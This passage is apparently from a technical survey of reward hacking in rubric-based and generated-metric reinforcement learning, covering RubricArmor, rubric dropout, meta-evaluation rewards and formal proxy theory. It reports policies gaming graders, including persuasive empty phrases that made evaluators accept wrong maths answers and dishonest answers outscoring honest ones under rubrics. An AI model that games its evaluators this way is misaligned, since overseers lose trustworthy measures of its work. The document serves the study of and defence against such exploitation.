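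### RubricArmor: attacking a rubric before training

RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Rubric Armor* (October 2026), is meant to find the faults in a rubric before any policy can exploit them. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only for Paris, so it gives full marks to an answer that adds that Paris is in Asia. In another, the rubric requires a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition has to contain, so a wrong definition passes.

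A language model writes the first rubric from the request alone, usually with four or five criteria of equal weight. Each round then has two steps.

1. **Attack.** An attacker model writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion while failing the task, and describes what is wrong with it. A grader checks each criterion. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm. The judge receives the request, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric or the score.
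2. **Repair.** A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect. The grader marks the same answer again, and it must now fail at least one criterion. A reviewer then checks that the new criteria catch the defect for a sound reason and don't exclude other valid answers.

The repaired rubric becomes the target for the next attack, and a record of past attacks and repairs guides later rounds. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair. The code checks in LEARN-Opt only test whether a metric runs, so they have no equivalent of this attack.

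RubricArmor considers only answers with full marks, but in training an answer just needs to score higher than the policy's other answers. Answer B from the worked example fails the most important criterion, so it would not count as a successful attack, even though it ties with A. RubricArmor can therefore add missing criteria and sharpen vague ones, but it doesn't stop an answer from making up for failing an important criterion by meeting easy ones.

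### How much the repairs helped

Yang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. A rubric was right if it gave the better answer a higher score. A tie counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows average accuracy over nine sets of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the rubrics, and GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers.

| Method | Accuracy |
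|---|---|
| Rubric from a single prompt | 70.11% |
| ChasingTail, the best rival method | 73.97% |
| RubricArmor, attacker only describes possible defects | 71.69% |
| RubricArmor, attacker writes answers without deliberate defects | 72.80% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.09% |

The full system gained 6.98 points over a single prompt, more than the combined gains of the two partial versions (1.58 and 2.69). Asking a model to criticise its own rubric seems to achieve little unless the model must also produce a bad answer that passes. The repairs mostly improved existing criteria rather than adding new ones. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

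Using a stronger model to write the rubric sometimes helped more than the repairs. On JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with objectively correct answers, RubricArmor raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6%. A single prompt to GLM-5.1 reached 85.4%, and RubricArmor added only 0.9 points. A model that can solve the question can put the answer in the rubric, which probably explains much of the difference. RubricArmor also requires each criterion to state the facts needed to judge it, so its repairs may work partly by adding the answer to the rubric. But on the set of subtle chat requests, RubricArmor with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite beat a single prompt to GLM-5.1, 78.7% to 72.6%.

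The second test was whether better rubrics produce better policies. Yang and colleagues wrote rubrics for 2,000 real user requests and trained three small models on them. They scored each model on five measures, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. The largest gains were for Qwen2.5-3B, whose length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for ChasingTail. For Qwen3-4B, RubricArmor led the best rival by only 0.3 points on the same measure, and Yang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs.

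The trained models also improved on a hard part of HealthBench, although none of the training requests came from it. Their average scores rose by 2.0 to 3.3 points, and RubricArmor had the highest average for each of the three models.

Yang and colleagues call these results indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking. Training was probably too short for a strong test, since each policy received only about 47 updates (three passes through the 2,000 requests, with 128 requests per update). In the experiments with added biases, exploitation began at step 68 at the earliest, and Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy with the weak grader peaked on HealthBench at step 200. Batch sizes differ between these projects, so the steps aren't directly comparable, but a longer run would be more informative.

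### Who checks the attack

The attacker, quality judge, repair model and reviewer are all the same language model with different prompts. If that model treats a false claim as true, the attacker is unlikely to use the claim as a defect and the judge is unlikely to recognise it as one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the rubric.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *ImpossibleRubrics* how much the choice of judge can matter. They had models write rubrics for requests that demanded a firm conclusion the supplied evidence couldn't support. One request asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, though the supplied documents contained no such number. A generated rubric gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no prevention trials. An answer with that figure scored 100 out of 100,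 while an honest answer scored 36.

Across 150 such requests, an attacker could exploit the rubrics of 11 models in 8% to 26% of cases, meaning a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one. But these rates depend on the model that decides which answers are dishonest. For 45 particularly hard requests, Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept the rubrics, answers and scores fixed. The rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. RubricArmor's quality judge makes a similar decision in every round, so a different judge could lead to quite different repairs.

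### Hiding some criteria at each step

Rubric dropout leaves the rubric alone and changes how training uses it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, a separate team from RubricArmor's, hide a random selection of criteria at every training step:

reward = Σ m_j w_j c_j / Σ m_j w_j

where m_j is 1 if criterion j counts at that step and 0 if it is hidden. The policy samples several answers to each request, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the answers in a group therefore have to face the same criteria, or the comparison between them would be unfair.

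Hiding some of the criteria is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion from raising the score every time. An answer that is better in many ways still wins under most selections of criteria. In the worked example, A leads B by 0.86 to 0.55 when the criterion on warning signs is hidden, but when the one on urgent help is hidden, B gets full marks and A gets 0.47.

Minglai Yang and colleagues trained policies with GPT-4o mini as the grader and checked progress every 20 steps with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the medical score given by Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score given by GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. The table shows the scores Claude gave the largest policy, which had eight billion parameters.

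| Test | Highest score, no dropout | Highest score, about half hidden | Average over steps 400–600, no dropout | Average over steps 400–600, about half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (HealthBench-Hard) | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science (ResearchQA) | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and hiding 60% was worse on the medical test than hiding none. Dropout is less effective when two criteria are nearly the same, because one can keep rewarding a trick while the other is hidden. Hiding similar criteria together gave better results.

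Stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout did. The policy without dropout reached 67.5% in science, above the 57.4% that dropout maintained later. But finding the peak from scores requires the stronger grader, which costs about 20 times as much per token. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are without it. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger models' scores peaked.

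Dropout also can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. An answer that places Paris in Asia would get full marks whichever criteria were hidden. Dropout and RubricArmor therefore address different problems and could work together.

### Rewards from general questions

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, do without a rubric for each request. People write a few general questions, such as "Is the answer correct?", and one or more evaluator models answer them for every request in the dataset. The reward is

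r(x, y) = Σ_j v_j Σ_k w_k log p_jk

where x is the request, y is the policy's answer, and p_jk is the probability that evaluator j gives the wanted reply to question k. People also set the weights v_j for the evaluators and w_k for the questions.

The logarithm makes it hard to compensate for a serious failure. With two equally weighted questions, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a reward of −1.39. Probabilities of 0.01 and 1 give −4.61, even though their average is slightly higher. In a rubric's weighted sum, by contrast, a missed criterion lowers the score only by its own share of the weight.

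Rentschler and Roberts first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school maths problems, using only the question about correctness for the reward. The model being trained was also the evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to that of an otherwise identical version trained with the answer key. Some of this rise may have come from learning to put the final answer in the box that the scoring program reads, which either reward would encourage.

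With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to make the evaluator reply "Yes" to wrong solutions by using empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgements of four evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy found phrases that worked on most of them. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and even with 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

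General questions can also target how a model reasons. In one experiment, each policy's prompt contained the true answer during training and a random wrong answer during testing. Policies trained with the answer key, or with the question about correctness, often argued for whatever answer they were given. A policy trained with a question about whether the solution followed logically was still right over 80% of the time.

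For reading comprehension, Rentschler and Roberts combined an answer key with a question about whether the text supported the answer. Average accuracy on eight datasets was 57.0%, compared with 62.1% for the answer key alone, and most of the drop came from one dataset. On a separate test, where the model has to follow a text that contradicts common knowledge, the combination scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for the answer key alone. The model therefore learned something from the extra question that it did not learn from the answer key, but lost some ordinary accuracy.

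### Two literatures on the same problem

Researchers used rubrics to evaluate language models before using them as rewards. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do largely the same job, since both score the quality of generated text. Both can reward features that only correlate with quality, such as length, and researchers in both fields have to work out how to test a scorer against human judgement. Yet when Gehrmann analysed citations from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of the papers that either field cited came from the other.

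He tested a 2022 translation metric on a benchmark for reward models, where the task was to pick the translation that people had rated higher. On hard English-to-Chinese pairs, the metric, which has only 550 million parameters, was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For translations into English, it did clearly worse than GPT-4o. The benchmark's builders had concluded that hard translations needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tested any translation metrics.

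Gehrmann also found that general-purpose models did worse on one benchmark for metrics than a metric trained for the task. The task was to decide whether an article supports a summary of it. The trained metric had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, and the best language model he prompted reached 0.50.

Researchers on translation and summarisation knew about reward hacking years before rubric-based training. In the 2010s, some trained models directly on metrics that count the words shared with a reference text, and the models learned to produce high-scoring text that wasn't fluent. Metrics that compare meaning reduced the problem. Gehrmann notes that an influential 2020 project on learning to summarise from human preferences used neither those newer metrics nor the existing collections of human judgements.

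## How a generated metric comes to favour the wrong policy

A metric can agree with the intended goal on most policies and still give a bad one the highest score. It may measure the wrong thing, for example by scoring a simulated ant's speed without checking whether the ant runs in circles. It may measure roughly the right thing with some error, and the highest-scoring policy is then often one whose score the error has inflated. Or training may produce behaviour that nobody considered when choosing the metric, for which a high score no longer indicates success.

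These problems need different remedies. For instance, running a policy more times reduces random error but does not fix a metric that measures the wrong quantity.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies for simulations of traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on the proxies, then scored the agents on the true reward that each proxy replaced.

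| Fault | Example from traffic control | Proxies for which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Gives too little weight to harsh acceleration | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong concept | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | Measures speed only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

Average speed shows how a sensible proxy can fail, though nine proxies are too few to show which fault is worst. The agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Small neural networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop them on the slip road. Stopping them raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway kept moving, even though the people in the stopped cars never got to work.

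In four of the five failures, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning.

Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between each proxy and the true reward over 30 rollouts. Most correlations were strongly positive, including some for proxies that agents later exploited. A high correlation on ordinary behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a metric is safe to optimise.

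Whether a metric is faulty also depends on whose goal it serves. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treated health risk as the proxy and cost to the patient as the true goal, for a patient who struggles to afford treatment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reversed this, with health as the true goal and a proxy that favoured cheaper treatment. A language model given only the instruction "manage the patient's glucose" cannot determine which of these goals the user has.

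Generated metrics can have all three faults. The judge in the Gran Turismo system, for example, received at most the first three minutes of a race, which is a fault of scope. Generated metrics can also contain coding errors, which this classification doesn't cover, such as comparing an angle in radians with a limit in degrees.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Even a metric of the right quantity will contain some error, and choosing the highest score tends to choose error along with quality. If a search trains eight candidates and their metric scores follow a normal distribution, the winner's score is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If true quality is also normally distributed, the winner's expected quality is

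expected true score = correlation × 1.42

where the correlation is between the metric and true quality. At a correlation of 0.7, the winner is 1.0 standard deviations better than average. At 0.3, it is only 0.43 better. A random choice would score 0, so even the weak metric helps, but the winner is much less impressive than its score suggests.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a formula that makes the source of the gap clearer. It splits a learned reward into two parts:

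r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is true acceptability, s is some feature that the reward favours for no good reason, and α is the weight on the true part. If α is 0.5, and q and s are independent and vary equally, the correlation between r and q is 0.71. The winner of eight is then about 1.0 standard deviations above average on q and also 1.0 above average on s. Half of its lead comes from the irrelevant feature.

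The same metric gets worse as a search progresses, because later candidates are often variations on one good reward and so may differ less in quality. If the spread of q shrinks to a third while s varies as much as before, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.32. A metric that easily separated good ants from bad ones in the first round could be nearly useless for choosing between good ones in the fifth.

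Adding candidates raises both the winner's expected metric score and its expected true score. With 40 candidates and a correlation of 0.7, these are 2.16 and 1.51. The gap between them grows from 0.43 to 0.65, but the winner is still better on average than one chosen from fewer candidates.

We can also compare correlations with the percentages that studies of judges usually report. With normal distributions, a metric with a correlation of 0.7 orders a random pair of candidates correctly 75% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.3 does so 60% of the time.

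Testing the winning policy again on new rollouts gives a fairer estimate of its metric score, because luck in the original runs won't repeat. But if the metric rewards an irrelevant feature and the policy has that feature every time, the new score will still include that reward.

### Rare, enormous errors

The calculation is very different if errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a metric is exactly right for 95% of candidates, but a fault adds a huge, variable amount to the scores of the other 5%, which are of average quality. Whenever a batch includes any of these mis-scored candidates, the one with the largest error gets the highest score.

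| Candidates | Chance that a faulty score wins | Winner's expected true score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 0.94 |
| 40 | 87% | 0.28 |

With this metric, training five times as many candidates makes the selected policy much worse. If the metric overrates policies that behave badly, as a speed metric that rewards skidding would, the top-scoring policy could be worse than one chosen at random.

A small test could easily miss the problem, because ten randomly chosen candidates would include no faulty scores 60% of the time. LEARN-Opt's ablation is more consistent with a few faulty scores than with a small error in every score, because a few failed searches could explain most of the gap on the ant task.

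Large errors have the advantage that a person can often see them. Someone who watches the winning policy will notice an ant on its back, but probably won't notice that the policy is 0.4 standard deviations worse than its score implies.

### When judges share a mistake

Imagine three judges comparing two policies, each right 74% of the time, which is roughly how often GPT-4.1 agreed with people about the racing agents. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

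0.74³ + 3 × 0.74² × 0.26 = 0.83

If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 74%.

Partly shared mistakes matter more in large panels. Suppose a misunderstanding common to all judges causes half of each judge's mistakes, affecting 13% of all pairs, and the other mistakes are independent. Three judges are then right 82% of the time, almost as often as before. Nine fully independent judges would be right 94% of the time, but a panel with the shared misunderstanding can't exceed 87%, however many judges it has.

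The same problem arises when one language model writes both the reward and the metric. If it misreads the description 10% of the time for each, and the errors are independent, it will misread the description for both only 1% of the time. When it makes a mistake only in the reward, the correct metric usually gives the resulting policy a low score, and the search discards it. If the model always makes the same mistake in both, the error goes unnoticed in the full 10% of cases.

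LEARN-Opt's rewards and metrics rely on the same column names, so a mistake in those names is especially likely to affect both. If the agent that assigns the names labelled the ant's sideways speed as forward speed, the ant would learn to run sideways and get an excellent score on the metric. All three analysers' results would agree, and the scores would rise from round to round as in a successful search.

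A person who watched one video would notice this immediately, and a metric from a different source, such as the robot's position on a map, might also reveal it. The closed loop in the Gran Turismo experiments had no such independent check.

### Rankings that change as policies improve

Selection can also go wrong because the search compares rewards too early. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RHYVE* on a task where a robot arm opens a drawer. One of their three rewards gave plenty of credit for early progress, while the other two were closer to the actual task.

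Wu and colleagues paused training at several points and made copies of the policy. They trained each copy for another 50 to 400 updates on a different reward, then used a supplied success measure to pick the best copy. Starting from the same policy makes the comparison fairer than training a new policy from scratch on each reward. They repeated the tests and counted a winner as reliable if it won at least 75% of them and its lead was clearly above zero.

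| Training step | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| 1,000 | Unreliable | Unreliable | Reward X | Reward X |
| 1,500 | Reward Y | Reward Y | Unreliable | Reward X |
| 2,000 | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |

Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings become informative once a policy is competent enough. The results at step 500 support this, since a policy that can't reach the drawer gives little basis for comparing rewards. But no test was reliable at step 2,000 either. At step 1,500, short and long tests reliably favoured different rewards, so a consistent winner may be only the reward that helps most over the next few updates.

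The best plan may therefore use more than one reward. A short warm-up on the early-progress reward before switching reached an average peak success score of 0.389, compared with 0.215 for training on the task-like reward throughout. By the end of training, the scores were 0.163 with the warm-up and 0.022 without it. Results varied so much between the eight runs that the difference in peaks could be due to chance (p = 0.305). The warm-up also wasn't the best choice for every set of rewards written by language models.

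People supplied the success measure in these experiments, so a badly generated metric did not cause the changes in ranking. Even a perfect metric could lead to the wrong choice of reward if the policies were compared too early in training. This is a risk for any system that saves computing power by comparing partly trained agents, as the Gran Turismo system does. The evidence that it affects results is narrow, however. On a ball-balancing task, the reliable winner also changed during training, but every method reached the maximum score, so the choice of reward did not affect the peak. On a cube-stacking task, every method failed.

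### Choosing from a fixed set of policies

Formal work on reward hacking asks when a proxy is safe to use at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

proxy(B) > proxy(A) but true(B) < true(A)

In that case, switching from A to B looks like an improvement but makes things worse. The proxy is unhackable if no such pair exists.

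One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. It leaves out the kitchen, but never gives a worse result a higher score than a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic alone a higher score than a clean bedroom and kitchen.

A proxy that leaves out detail, such as how much each room is worth, can be safe or unsafe depending on the values involved. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth the most, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the count is higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning only the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more.

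Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The result applies to a choice among eight finished candidates, but it doesn't show that a particular generated metric is unhackable. To be unhackable, the metric must not reverse the true reward's ordering of any of the 28 pairs those candidates form. Selecting the best candidate requires less, because the metric only has to rank that candidate first.

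Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition for trusting the comparison of two particular policies. They treat a reward function as a direction, with one coordinate for each action in each state. The angle between two reward functions, after removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, is zero only if they rank all policies identically. Policy B is at least as good as policy A for every goal within an angle θ of the proxy if

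(proxy(B) − proxy(A)) / distance(A, B) ≥ sin θ × |R|

Here, the distance measures how differently the two policies behave, based on how often each takes every action in every state, and |R| is the length of the proxy's reward vector. A small lead is enough if the policies behave almost identically, but not if they behave very differently. The test requires a bound on θ and an estimate of how often each policy visits each state. That estimate is hard to get for a robot with continuous joint angles.

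### Training until the proxy and the goal part

Training searches a far larger set of policies, including those that choose actions with any mixture of probabilities. For that set, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The same result holds for the smaller set of policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

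The result holds because a policy's average total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently at all, a small change in behaviour can always raise one and lower the other. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend on single steps, so it does not directly cover a video model's evaluation of a whole run. A hackable proxy may still work well in practice, because training may never lead to the harmful change.

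Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They used small artificial environments, mostly grids, trees and random networks of states, and created proxies by blending the true reward with a random one. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. That figure depends on how they built the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for generated metrics. The pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Language models trained on rubrics have shown a similar rise and fall.

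Their explanation is geometric. A walker who wants to go north might follow a sign pointing north-east. At first, every step also takes the walker north. Then the walker reaches a long wall that runs 20° south of east, and follows it because it still leads partly north-east. Every 100 metres along the wall takes the walker 42 metres further in the sign's direction but 34 metres south. In reinforcement learning, the walls correspond to the limits on what any policy can do in the environment.

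The remedy is to stop training when progress on the proxy becomes too slow for the change in behaviour it requires. If the true goal is within an angle θ of the proxy, training should stop once the rate of progress falls below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. In the example, θ is 45°, so the limit is 71% of the fastest rate. Progress along the wall is 42%, so the walker stops at the wall.

This rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the walker's real goal had been due east, which is also 45° from the sign, following the wall would have gained 94 metres for every 100 walked. The rule can't tell this case from the original one, so it has to stop in both, and here stopping loses reward. The guarantee also requires a correct upper limit on θ and no longer holds if the true angle is larger.

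### Staying near a policy that people trust

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy whose behaviour is already acceptable, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

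For a correlation r, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the base policy's reward per step. The quantity χ² measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. It is 0 if they are identical, and 1 if, for example, the new policy spends all its time on situations and actions that made up half of the base policy's experience.

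With a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, a correlation of 0.7 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.27. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives −0.18, so the policy might have become worse. The guarantee also fails if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does. For example, a correlation measured on ordinary driving provides no information about cars that park on the slip road forever.

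This suggests training on the proxy with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
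| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without the penalty, training on the proxy was worse than not training. With it, the policies beat the base policy on every task, although the improvement in the pandemic task was small compared with that from training on the true reward. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A user with only a generated metric could not choose the strength this way, and would also need some trusted scores to estimate r.

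Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the idea by considering every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these. Their guarantee is

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.7, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.27 to 0.32. With a correlation of 0.3, the guaranteed gain is still negative. The method needs the same overlap with the base policy and a correct value for r. In five environments, it had better worst-case results than the penalty used by Laidlaw and colleagues. A version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features also shows which weights would do the most damage, so a person could check whether that worst case is realistic.

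Both methods are for training, but their inequalities hold for any policy that meets the conditions. Someone choosing among eight finished candidates could therefore use the inequalities to reject the top-scoring one if it differed too much from a trusted policy for its score to be reliable.

### Warnings that misfired

Automatic warnings are a more practical defence, but a warning rule is itself a metric and can be wrong. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write rewards for small grid puzzles, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. After a short training run, their system warned the model of possible reward hacking if

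mean reward > 0.5 and success rate < 0.2

The rule is meant for cases like one where the agent received a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and collected a high reward, but solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

On one door puzzle, success rose from 58.3% with a single attempt at writing the reward to 97.6% with up to three rounds of warnings and revisions. On a harder puzzle, it rose from 31.2% to 86.7%. Much of this gain seems to have come from the prompt's fixed list of common mistakes. With the list but no warnings, success rates were 87.6% and 70.7%, and the remaining differences from the results with warnings could be due to chance.

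The warning about reward hacking sometimes lowered success even on puzzles. In a smaller test with three runs, removing it raised success on the harder puzzle from 71% to 100%. Youting Wang and colleagues think false alarms had led the language model to change rewards that were already working.

On two running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the rule failed every time. These tasks have no point at which the robot succeeds, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero. The mean reward was around 2,000, above the limit of 0.5, so every round produced a warning. In response, the language model removed useful parts of the reward. The average score on HalfCheetah was 2,040, compared with 2,190 for a single attempt with no revisions.

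The researchers replaced the rule for running tasks with one based on the trend in the scores. The new rule triggered a warning if the average score in the second half of the short run was less than 90% of the first-half average, or if the two differed by less than 5%. This removed the false alarms about reward hacking but hardly improved the results. HalfCheetah reached 2,215, statistically indistinguishable from the single attempt. Hopper scored 472, below the 525 it had reached with the faulty warnings. Training Hopper on its standard reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 raised its score from 453 to 882, so it mainly needed more training.
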